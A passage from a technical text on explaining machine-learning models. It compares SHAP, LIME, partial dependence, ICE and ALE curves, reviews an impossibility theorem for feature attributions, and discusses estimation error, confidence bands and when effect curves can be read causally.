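The mismatch can occur without an interaction. In the 20-house example, the average size is 120 square metres and the model adds €2,000 per square metre. The interventional value of size for an 80-square-metre house is 2,000 × (80 − 120) = −€80,000, even though a larger size would raise the predicted price. Because the model is linear, dividing this value by the difference from the mean, −40 square metres, recovers the slope of €2,000 per square metre.

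### Partial dependence inside a Shapley value

For two features, the interventional Shapley value is a combination of partial dependence and the prediction itself. Let m be the average prediction. When only one feature is known, the expected prediction is its partial dependence, PD₁(x1) or PD₂(x2), so the two-feature Shapley formula becomes

φ1 = ½[PD₁(x1) − m] + ½[f(x1, x2) − PD₂(x2)].

To see what happens to an interaction, define the remainder

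r(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − PD₁(x1) − PD₂(x2) + m.

The second bracket then equals PD₁(x1) − m + r(x1, x2), so

φ1 = [PD₁(x1) − m] + ½·r(x1, x2).

The formula for φ2 has the same form. If f = g + h, the remainder is zero and the Shapley value of the first feature equals its centred partial dependence, g(x1) − E[g(X1)]. Otherwise, each feature's Shapley value also includes half of the remainder. With more features, the formula has a remainder for every group of interacting features and divides it equally among them.

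For the case (1, 0.5) in the product model, PD₁(1) − m is −0.8 and the remainder is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Adding half the remainder, 0.65, to −0.8 gives −0.15 again. Padmanabhan and colleagues list as a limitation that SHAP assumes features contribute independently. If this means that SHAP leaves out interactions, it is inaccurate. SHAP values include interactions, but a reader can't separate them from the rest of the value.

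Plotting the Shapley values of many cases against the feature's value, in a SHAP dependence plot, makes interactions easier to see. In an additive model, the points lie on a single curve. In the product model, the Shapley values for cases with x1 = v have a standard deviation of 0.3|v|, so the points spread out vertically as x1 moves away from zero.

Asashiba and colleagues describe a way to turn these points into an effect curve, which is to average the Shapley values at each feature value. In the product model this gives

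½·v·(0.8v) − 0.4 = 0.4(v² − 1),

the same as the ALE curve. Grömping's objection that ALE mixes correlation with interaction therefore applies to this average too, although the individual Shapley values come from the interventional version.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that attributions can fail in this way for a wide range of models. In the paper's setting, an analyst sees the attributions for one case and wants to know how the prediction changes, such as whether it rises or falls, when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction.

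The theorem has four premises:

1. The attributions are complete, which means that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data.
2. They are linear. If f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the number that its own function would get alone.
3. Some of the baseline data lie outside the range of ±δ around the case's value.
4. The possible models include functions that behave in any given way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it.

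Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy the first two premises. Integrated gradients add up the slopes of f along a straight line from a baseline input to the case. Conditional Shapley values violate the second premise when features are correlated, because adding a column that the model ignores can change another feature's value. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's attributions need not be complete. The fourth premise holds for neural networks of moderate size, but not for linear regression.

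Suppose the analyst uses some rule that turns the attributions into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Call the rule's sensitivity its lowest chance of a correct verdict among all falling models, and its specificity the lowest chance among all rising models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each. A rule that always answers "falling" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to more than 100%, so a rule that recognises every falling model with at least 90% probability is right at most 10% of the time for some rising model.

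The proof constructs a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. For example, suppose there is one feature, the baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the case being explained is x = 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction, which is 0 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x.

To give both models an attribution of 1 instead, subtract

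3.125·max(|x| − 0.2, 0)

from each. This term is zero within 0.2 of the case and averages 1 over the baseline, so the average prediction falls to −1 while the prediction at the case stays at 0. Near the case, one model still rises and the other still falls. Similar changes could produce any other attribution. The attribution depends on predictions far from the case, but the analyst's question concerns only those nearby.

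The theorem also applies to inferring "no effect" from an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. The case (1, 0.8) in the product model shows that a value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

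### Average cases and the experiments

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case over all possible models, so it does not mean that SHAP points the wrong way half the time in models people actually train. An obvious reply to the theorem is therefore that its counterexamples may be rare in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer with an average-case result for the models f = a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain each model's prediction at x = 1. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models. These models are too simple to satisfy the fourth premise, so the errors do not require complicated functions.

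They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction to see whether the prediction tended to rise. They then tried to predict this result by checking whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, using 40 different thresholds. In a second task, they tried to identify the features to which the prediction was most sensitive.

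SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain slopes, slopes averaged over noisy copies of the case, and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

The results for rising and falling predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the threshold rule ignores whether a feature is above or below its baseline. Even for the linear house-price model, the rule would imply that a larger size lowers the price of every small house. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since a baseline with every feature at its minimum, which no case can be below, generally worked better than one with every feature at its mean. A rule that divided by the distance from the baseline might have done better with SHAP. The theorem does not have this weakness, because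 it covers every rule that uses only the attributions for a given case.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributions to groups of features instead, and criticises the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complex functions and suggesting no alternative. Both criticisms go too far, because the fourth premise requires only two straight pieces outside the neighbourhood, and Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend an alternative. Grouping, however, doesn't solve the analyst's problem in the product model. The group of x1 and x2 would get −0.3 for the case (1, 0.5), which does not show the direction of either effect.

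### What direct queries prove about ICE curves

An analyst who wants to know what f predicts near a case can instead change the case and record the prediction. No theorem about attributions applies, because the recorded prediction is itself the quantity of interest.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes when the task is to detect whether a feature matters at all. They assume that the slope of f never exceeds L. A function with a limited slope needs some width to change by ε, so a random query has a reasonable chance of landing on the change. With n queries over a range δ, the chance of detecting it is

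1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ,

and the test never raises a false alarm. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a chance of 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

An ICE curve gives a model's predictions for one case as one feature varies over a grid of values and the others stay fixed. It correctly shows how the prediction responds to that feature, except for changes that fall between grid points. This is an advantage over SHAP for questions such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score.

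Partial dependence lacks this advantage. The models f = x1·x2 and f = −x1·x2 have the same flat partial dependence curve for x1, but opposite ICE curves for the case (1, 0.5). An average over many cases cannot generally show what would happen to one of them. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer ICE for dividing credit for a prediction among features, because ICE curves don't do that.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

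Selbæk and Hammer instead compare the methods by how well the model's predictions can be reconstructed from each explanation, which should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves and compare the sum with the model's predictions for new cases. The score is R², the share of the variance in those predictions that the sum reproduces.

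Partial dependence and ALE already provide curves. For SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 bins by feature value and average the Shapley values in each bin. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its mean. They do not include ICE in the comparison.

The study uses 13 real data sets and four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average scores over 20 random splits of each data set. In the last column, each curve is multiplied by its own constant, chosen by least squares, before the curves are added.

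| Explanation | Curves added unchanged | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets, while ALE and partial dependence showed no statistically significant difference. However, rescaling reduced SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead came from the size of the curves. LIME gained the most from rescaling because its penalty makes the slopes too small.

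To check whether the binning alone could explain SHAP's lead, Selbæk and Hammer applied it to the model's predictions instead of the Shapley values, which produces an M plot for each feature. After rescaling, the M plots scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence.

The ranking depends on whether the features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer prove that with independent features, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation of f by a sum of one-feature functions. Partial dependence beat SHAP in each of five simulated data sets with independent features, by an average of 0.005. The proof does not apply to dependent features.

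The product model shows how large the difference can be when features are correlated. The shares in the table are calculated from the exact curves, without LIME's penalty.

| Explanation | Curve for each feature | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0% |
| ALE | 0.4(v² − 1) | 92% |
| SHAP, averaged | 0.4(v² − 1) | 92% |
| LIME, averaged | 0.8(v² − 1) | 56% |
| Best possible sum | 0.49(v² − 1) | 95% |

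Even with a score of 92%, the curves can wrongly predict what happens after a change. For the case (1, 0.5), the sum of the two ALE curves and the average prediction is 0.5, which matches the model's prediction. If x1 changes to −1, the sum stays at 0.5 but the model's prediction falls to −0.5. The score doesn't reflect this error because it uses only real cases, and cases such as (−1, 0.5) are rare. A high score shows that an explanation summarises predictions where the data lie, not that a user could rely on the curves to choose which feature to change.

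Selbæk and Hammer also removed one data set because partial dependence failed so badly for a support vector machine on that data set that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence for their own argument about dependence. The published averages therefore make partial dependence look somewhat safer than it was.

A large gain from rescaling partial dependence curves gives an analyst reason to distrust the original curves. In simulations with independent features, rescaling changed the curves' score by at most 0.4% for three of the four types of model, while random forests lost a few per cent, so the normal level differs between model types. With a correlation of 0.85, the gain ranged from 4% for random forests to 59% for neural networks.

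The methods differ little in how well they predict the real outcome. On the classification data sets, the models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the sum of the SHAP curves, 0.890 for partial dependence, 0.870 for ALE and 0.845 for LIME. A linear model fitted directly to the features reached 0.883.

### Importance from accumulated local effects

People often use SHAP to rank features, which they can also do with effect curves. A simple measure of a feature's importance is the variance of its ALE curve over all cases. For the product model this variance is 0.32, but it would be zero if the features were uncorrelated, because the curve would be flat.

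*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* therefore adds a measure that includes interactions. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate the change in the prediction across each case's interval, as for an ALE curve.
2. Link one change from each interval into a path, and add up the changes along the path. Repeat this until every change belongs to a path.
3. Calculate the variance of the resulting curves over all paths and feature values, after shifting the curves so that they meet near the middle of the range.

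One version links changes of similar rank, so the smallest changes in each interval form one path. Noise in a tree-based model can inflate the result, because this version groups the lowest errors in one path and the highest in another. A second version links cases with similar values of the other features, so the errors can partly cancel.

For x1 in the product model, the total variance of the paths is 0.68, and the excess over 0.32 comes from the interaction. If the features were uncorrelated, the total would be 1 even though the average curve would be flat, so the measure captures an effect that the curve does not show. In the unused-feature model, the measure is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, while averaging the squares of the conditional Shapley values gives 0.52 and 0.16.

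Interventional Shapley values also give 1 and 0 in that model, but they require reliable extrapolation. A simulation tests this by fitting a neural network to each of 100 data sets of 200 cases. The two features are almost equal, and the outcome is x1 + x2² plus noise. Importance is measured as the standard deviation, so the correct values are about 0.29 for x1 and 0.30 for x2.

| Measure | x1: mean (standard deviation) | x2: mean (standard deviation) | Most unequal result (x1, x2) |
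|---|---|---|---|
| ALE curve | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | (0.202, 0.379) |
| Interventional Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | (0.689, 0.005) |

Both measures are close to correct on average, but a single Shapley result can be badly wrong. In the worst data set, the Shapley measure gave almost all the importance to x1. The path-based measures were about as stable as the variance of the ALE curve.

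The simulation suits ALE because the features are extremely correlated and the true function has no interactions. The values treated as correct also depend on the assumption that a feature's importance should come only from its own term in the formula.

### Conflicting explanations and human readers

Selbæk and Hammer cite Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods routinely disagree about the features behind a prediction. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. For the case (1, 0.5) in the product model, correctly calculated results differ between methods. The interventional Shapley values for x1 and x2 are equal, the conditional values have opposite signs (0.15 for x1 and −0.45 for x2), and LIME's slope for x2 is twice its slope for x1.

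Researchers often use quality scores to choose between conflicting explanations, but some of these scores are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to their curves or shuffling the curves' values, then checked how often each of six scores ranked the original above the damaged version. Their own score did so 97% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, which measures whether changing the features shifts the prediction as the attributions suggest, did so 98% of the time. Two scores that favor explanations concentrated on a few features ranked the original higher only 32% and 35% of the time. Noise often exaggerated one feature, which made the damaged explanation look simpler.

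A more direct test, which researchers call simulatability, is to have people predict a model's output from an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer describe their score as an automated version of this test. The score measures the information a formula can extract from an explanation, so a set of 40 curves could score well and still be useless to a reader. The 25-person CALM study tested readers, but it compared regional curves with heat maps. Neither study shows whether people understand ICE or partial dependence plots better than SHAP plots.

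Without such evidence, the best way to choose a method is by the question it needs to answer. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend SHAP or LIME for explaining why a patient received a certain prediction, and partial dependence or ICE for showing how one variable affects predicted risk. The table extends this approach to the other methods, including MUCE, which Ruiz-España and colleagues have not yet compared with SHAP or LIME.

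| Method | Question answered | Output | Data needed | Correlation | Interaction | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | How would this prediction change with one feature? | One curve per case | One case and a grid | Ignored, so may extrapolate | Visible when curves are not parallel | Misses joint changes |
| Partial dependence | How would the average prediction change if every case had this value? | One curve | All cases and a grid | Ignored, so may extrapolate | Averaged over all cases | Opposite effects cancel |
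| M plot | What is the average prediction for cases with this value? | One curve | Cases with similar values | Included in the curve | Mixed with correlation | Shows effects for unused features |
| ALE | What do small changes do, on average, near each value? | One curve | Cases near each value, in order | Little extrapolation | Mixed with correlation | Long rises may match no real case |
| MUCE | How high or low can the prediction go near this case? | Two curves | One case and feature ranges | Ignored, so may extrapolate | Included if the search finds it | Search can miss extremes |
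| Interventional Shapley | How does each feature contribute to the distance from the average if correlations are broken? | One number per feature | One case and a background sample | Ignored, so may extrapolate | Divided among the features | Sign need not show direction |
| Conditional Shapley | How does learning each feature change the expected prediction? | One number per feature | One case and estimated conditional distributions | Moves credit between features | Divided among the features | Credits unused features |
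| LIME | Which linear function is closest to the model near this case? | One slope per feature | One case and a noise level | Usually ignored | Left out | Depends on the size of the neighbourhood |

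## Estimation error in effect curves

The comparison so far treats each curve as exact. In practice, an analyst estimates a curve from a finite sample, for a model trained on a finite sample, and different samples would have given a different curve. How much this matters depends on which curve the analyst wants to estimate.

### Three curves to estimate

Let f_true(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the true regression function, which a trained model f only approximates. "The partial dependence" can then mean three things:

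- the sample curve, which averages f(v, c) over the n cases at hand
- the model's population curve, E[f(v, C)], which averages the same model over everyone it could be applied to
- the true curve, E[f_true(v, C)], which replaces the model with the true regression function.

Suppose an algorithm produced the product model f = x1·x2, but the true function is x1·x2 + 0.3·x1. For the four cases used earlier, the sample curve for x1 is 0.1v. The model's population curve is flat at zero, and the true curve is 0.3v. Averaging over more cases moves the sample curve towards the population curve, but not towards the true curve.

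To describe how its model treated last year's 500 applicants, a bank needs only the sample curve, which is exact for those applicants. To know how the model will treat future applicants, it needs the population curve. A medical researcher who wants to learn how risk varies with age needs the true curve, though that curve may not show a causal effect.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* that the true curve can be undefined when features are strongly correlated, because a combination of values that never occurs has no expected outcome.

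### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the expected squared difference between the sample curve and the true curve at a value v into

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

| Source | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | Average gap between the population curves of models from the same algorithm and the true curve | A more suitable algorithm, often more training data |
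| Estimation bias | Average gap between a model's sample curve and its population curve | Using cases the model has not seen |
| Model variance | Variation between the population curves of models trained on different samples | More training data, or averaging several models |
| Estimation variance | Variation between sample curves when the model stays fixed | Averaging over more cases |

For partial dependence, the model bias at v is the average error of the predictions at v, weighted by the marginal distribution of the other features. Errors at unrealistic feature combinations therefore count as much as errors at realistic ones. The estimation bias is zero for cases held out from training, but it may not be zero for training cases, because the model has adapted to them.

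For a fixed model, the estimation variance is the variance of the ICE curves at v divided by the number of cases:

estimation variance = Var[f(v, C)] / n.

In the product model, an ICE curve for x1 has the value v·x2 at x1 = v. Since x2 has a variance of 1, the variance of the curves at that point is v². With 100 cases, the standard error of their average is √(v²/100) = |v|/10, which is 0.1 at x1 = 1 and 0.2 at x1 = 2. The exact average curve is flat, but the average of 100 curves could easily have a slope of 0.1 or −0.1. With four cases, the standard error at x1 = 1 is 0.5, so the slope of 0.1 in the earlier example is not unusual.

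A smooth sample curve is not evidence of precision. In this example, the average x2 in the sample determines the whole line, so an unusual sample tilts the line without making it look noisy.

Centring the curve removes the estimation variance caused by differences in height between the ICE curves. The remaining variance comes only from interactions with the feature of interest. In the unused-feature model, f = x1, the uncentred curve for x2 has a standard error of 0.1 at every value when estimated from 100 cases, and the centred curve has a standard error of zero.

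### What differs for accumulated local effects

ALE estimates are biased even on held-out cases. Part of the bias comes from the width of the intervals, and part from intervals that contain no cases and so give no information about the local effect.

Its estimation variance also depends on the number of cases per interval. If the n cases are split equally among K intervals, each average uses only n/K of them, so its variance is proportional to K/n instead of 1/n. Only interactions contribute to this variance, as with centred partial dependence.

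More intervals do not always make the whole curve noisier, because a smooth function changes less across a narrower interval. For the product model with 100 cases and 20 intervals, the rise of the ALE curve from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 has a standard error of about 0.1, about the same as for partial dependence.

When a model's predictions jump, however, ALE can be less precise than partial dependence. Suppose a model predicts x2 when x1 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Partial dependence estimates the average jump from all 100 cases, with a standard error of 0.1. ALE uses only the five cases in the interval that contains the jump. Among these, x2 has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the standard error is 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. ALE curves for tree-based models, which predict in steps, therefore need many cases.

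### A simulation with known curves

Heiß and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data from three functions. Each data set also included two features with no effect on the outcome.

| Setting | True function | Features in the function |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal | x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 | Standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman1 | 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 | Independent, spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
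| Wave interference | √(x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2·cos(θ1 − θ2)) | Independent, with x1 and x2 from 0.1 to 10 and angles from 0 to 2π |

The added noise had a standard deviation one fifth of the outcome's, and the samples had 1,250 or 10,000 cases. The models were XGBoost and a generalised additive model with smooth terms for single features and pairs. Each had a well-tuned version and one with settings chosen to overfit.

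They compared three ways of using the data:

1. Train the model on all the cases and calculate the curve from the same cases.
2. Train on 80% of the cases and calculate the curve from the other 20%.
3. Use five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the cases, calculates each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves.

They repeated every combination 30 times with new data and measured the centred curves at 100 quantiles of each feature, leaving out the first and last quantiles. The table shows the mean squared error for x1 in the correlated setting, using the well-tuned models and 1,250 cases.

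| Curve and model | Training cases | Held-out cases | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, additive model | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| Partial dependence, XGBoost | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, additive model | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| ALE, XGBoost | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

The choice of data matters far less for partial dependence here than the choice of model. The true curve is a line with slope 1, and the XGBoost curve typically differs from it by more than 0.5. On held-out cases, squared bias accounts for about 96% of the error. Increasing the sample to 10,000 cases reduces the error only from 0.30 to 0.18.

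Extrapolation is the likely reason, since x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The additive model has terms of the right form, so it can extrapolate correctly. ALE extrapolates little, and its error for XGBoost is much smaller, although it estimates a different true curve.

### Training cases or held-out cases

The simulation showed no systematic difference in bias between training and held-out cases for partial dependence, even for the overfitted models. For ALE at the smaller sample size, the bias was often considerably lower on training cases. Before this study, some practitioners preferred training cases because there are more of them, while others worried that an overfitted model would give a misleading curve on its own training data.

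Sample size explains most of the remaining differences. Heiß and colleagues separated model variance from estimation variance by keeping each XGBoost model fixed and recalculating its curve on 30 new samples. The table shows the results for x1 in the Friedman1 setting with 1,250 cases. Each cell lists the model variance first and the estimation variance second.

| Curve and model | Training cases | Held-out cases | Cross-validation |
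|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, tuned | 0.0209 + 0.0008 | 0.0241 + 0.0039 | 0.0182 + 0.0008 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.0833 + 0.0029 | 0.0974 + 0.0146 | 0.0432 + 0.0028 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.0229 + 0.0108 | 0.0200 + 0.0737 | 0.0147 + 0.0152 |
| ALE, overfitted | 0.4286 + 0.5962 | 1.5201 + 3.1399 | 0.0846 + 0.5727 |

The held-out set has 250 cases, a fifth of the total. As the formula predicts, the estimation variance of partial dependence is about five times as high on this set as on the full data. ALE is affected more because each interval contains only two or three of the 250 cases.

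A separate test used no trained model and varied the sample size n from 10 to a million cases. For features with interactions, the error of partial dependence fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. ALE's error was closer to K/n in small samples, where K is the number of intervals, and approached 1/n in larger ones. For features without interactions, ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many cases as intervals.

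Cross-validation roughly halved the model variance of partial dependence for the overfitted XGBoost model, because averaging five models cancels some of their errors. It also uses every case once for estimation, so its estimation variance was about as low as with training cases. The gain was small for the tuned model. In the correlated setting, cross-validation gave a larger ALE error than training cases did, probably because each fold again had only 250 cases to fill the intervals.

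Heiß and colleagues conclude that estimating effect curves from training cases is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may overfit. Their evidence covers only two kinds of model and a few features. The held-out strategy also trains its model on fewer cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using unseen cases to estimate the curves.

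The advice also depends on which model the curve is meant to describe. A cross-validated curve describes the average of five models, none of which is the one a bank has deployed. To estimate the deployed model's population curve, the bank should use as many representative cases as it can, even those with unknown outcomes, because partial dependence and ALE use only features and predictions.

### Confidence bands

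For a fixed model, Molnar and colleagues use the estimation variance to calculate a confidence band. At each value v, the band is the sample curve plus or minus t standard errors, where t comes from the t-distribution and is about 2 for 100 cases. In the product model, the band at x1 = 2 is therefore about ±0.4. The full band covers each point of the population curve with 95% confidence, but not necessarily all points at once.

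This band is too narrow for claims about the true curve because it leaves out the model variance. In the table above, estimation variance makes up about 4% of the total for partial dependence with the tuned model and training cases, so a band based on it alone would be about a fifth as wide as one that included both kinds of variance. Averaging over more cases would narrow the band further without adding evidence about whether retraining would give a similar curve.

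Molnar and colleagues include the model variance by refitting:

1. Train the algorithm on a random 63.2% of the cases and calculate the partial dependence from the rest.
2. Repeat this about 15 times and average the curves.
3. At each value v, calculate the variance s² of the m curves.
4. Draw the band at the average curve ± t·√[(1/m + c)·s²], where c is the number of held-out cases divided by the number of training cases.

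If each curve came from entirely new data, c would be zero. But the refits share many cases, so their curves are more alike than independent curves would be. With these proportions c is 0.58, which makes the band for 15 refits about three times as wide as it would be if c were zero.

Molnar and colleagues tested the bands with linear models, decision trees and random forests on simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 cases. Without the correction, bands meant to cover the average curve of the refitted models 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time. The correction raised this to between 80% and 98%. Adding more refits makes the bands too narrow, because it reduces 1/m without adding information to the data. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, and the bootstrap for more cautious bands. The bootstrap draws as many cases as the original data set contains, with replacement,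 so some cases appear several times and others not at all.

The same method applies to M plots, and refitting changed the interpretation of an M plot for age in a random forest that predicts heart disease from data on 918 patients. A single forest showed a bump at around 50, but the average of 15 forests was smoother there and had a wider band. Both showed a strong increase in risk at around 55. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also distinguishes between a fixed model and a learning algorithm, and warns that intervals for a fixed model understate the variance for conclusions about the data.

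Bootstrapping ALE is harder because the intervals normally depend on the sample, and curves with different intervals cannot be averaged point by point. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, therefore sets the intervals once, from the full data. The analyst then draws about 100 bootstrap samples, retrains the model on each, and calculates the retrained model's ALE curve from the same sample. The band runs between percentiles of these curves at each interval. More bootstrap samples make the percentiles more precise but do not systematically shrink the band.

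Okoli compares this with a simpler bootstrap that keeps the original model and resamples only the cases. Both are applied to an additive model that predicts the average mathematics scores of 160 schools. Resampling only the cases gave narrow bands for most features. Retraining gave much wider ones, so the simpler method had greatly exaggerated the reliability of the curves. For example, a column of random numbers seemed to have a patterned effect, but after retraining, its band overlapped the range expected from chance at every value.

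Okoli considers retraining mandatory for small data sets but accepts the simpler bootstrap for large ones if the analyst has validated the model properly. But validation does not remove model variance, which was still about two thirds of the total for ALE on training cases in the tuned XGBoost example with 1,250 cases. The simpler bootstrap is enough for the deployed model's population curve, whatever the size of the data set.

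No band based on refitting includes model bias. In the correlated simulation, the held-out partial dependence curves of the tuned XGBoost models had a standard deviation of about 0.11 and a typical bias of 0.54, so refitting would give a fairly narrow band around the wrong curve. MUCE's "uncertainty" does not account for this bias either, because it too describes a fixed model.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

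Refitting one algorithm also doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of algorithm. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* describes how real data sets often allow many models that are about equally accurate, known as a Rashomon set.

*Performance is not enough* (2023) compares a linear model, a decision tree, a neural network and a random forest. On the same test set, all four explain 72.9% of the variance and have a root mean squared error of 0.354, but their partial dependence curves for the three features clearly differ. For example, x2 has a stronger effect in the neural network than in the other three models. The 95% confidence intervals barely overlap, so an analyst who looked at only one of the models would have unjustified confidence in the relationship it shows.

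Accuracy alone is not enough to determine which of the four curves is closest to the true one. An analyst can look for patterns in the models' errors, which in this example would suggest using a more flexible model than the linear one. It also helps to plot the curves of several accurate models and rely only on what the curves have in common, although the models can share the same bias. This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how a deployed model behaves, since the other models' curves don't affect its predictions.

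Feature rankings are unstable for the same reason. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. It reports a feature that ranks first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another, although the models are almost equally accurate.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that people can also deliberately make partial dependence plots misleading.

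## When a curve can be read as a causal effect

A curve that shows the predicted price of a house rising with the number of rooms describes the model, not the house. The curve alone therefore does not justify concluding that building an extra room would raise the price. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists similar misreadings of attributions in published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

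*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes how one of several models that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict death from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because asthmatics with pneumonia went straight to intensive care and received better treatment. A curve for asthma would correctly show a lower predicted risk, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would put them in danger.

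### The back-door formula

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. E[Y | X = v] is the average outcome among cases that happen to have the value v, while E[Y | do(X = v)] is the average outcome if someone set X to v for every case. In 1993, Judea Pearl showed that the second average can sometimes be calculated without an experiment, using the back-door adjustment formula:

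E[Y | do(X = v)] = ∫ E[Y | X = v, C = c] dP(c).

The partial dependence is PD(v) = ∫ f(v, c) dP(c). Zhao and Hastie point out that this equals Pearl's back-door adjustment formula if the model f equals the true regression function. The curve then shows the causal effect of X on the outcome, provided that the other features C are the right ones to average over.

Whether to adjust for a feature depends on its causal role. A confounder affects both the feature of interest and the outcome. A mediator is affected by the feature of interest and in turn affects the outcome. In a study of exercise and heart disease, age could be a confounder because it affects both, and blood pressure could be a mediator because exercise lowers it.

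The causal reading has three conditions:

1. The model is close to the true regression function.
2. The other features block all confounding between the feature of interest and the outcome.
3. None of the other features is a consequence of the feature of interest.

In the talk *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, Zhao (2024) also lists overlap, which requires the data to contain every value of the feature of interest at every combination of the other features. Without overlap, the curve relies on extrapolation.

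Adding columns does not always help with the second condition. Suppose two hidden causes both affect a column, and one also affects X while the other affects the outcome. The causes may be independent over all cases, but they are related among cases with the same value in that column, because a low value of one has to go with a high value of the other. Including the column can therefore create a misleading association between X and the outcome.

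*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion, which combines the second and third conditions. An analyst needs outside knowledge of what causes what.

Zhao and Hastie try this on data from 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features block all confounding, and acknowledge that these assumptions are their own subjective judgement. The partial dependence curves of three models suggest that house prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the data's scale, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. In their view, such curves can suggest causal hypotheses but can't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully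 designed observational study.

### Identical data, different effects

The data cannot settle the question, as a small example shows. Suppose the outcome is Y = x1 + 2·x2 plus noise, and the model is exactly f = x1 + 2·x2. As in the two test models, both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The partial dependence at x1 = v is v + 2·E[x2] = v, which has a slope of 1. The M plot averages over cases with x1 = v, which gives v + 2·0.8v = 2.6v, a slope of 2.6.

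Suppose first that x2 causes x1, through x1 = 0.8·x2 + e, where e is independent noise. Then x2 is a confounder. Setting x1 to v does not change x2, whose mean stays at 0, so the average outcome is v and the causal effect of x1 is 1 per unit.

Now suppose that x1 causes x2, through x2 = 0.8·x1 + e, so that x2 is a mediator. Setting x1 to v moves the mean of x2 to 0.8v, and the average outcome becomes v + 1.6v = 2.6v. The total effect of x1 is 2.6, the sum of a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1.6 through x2.

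A hidden variable could also cause both features. The table compares the slopes of the curves with the total effects in all three situations.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of partial dependence | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of M plot | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Total effect if x2 causes x1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Total effect if x1 causes x2 | 2.6 | 2 |
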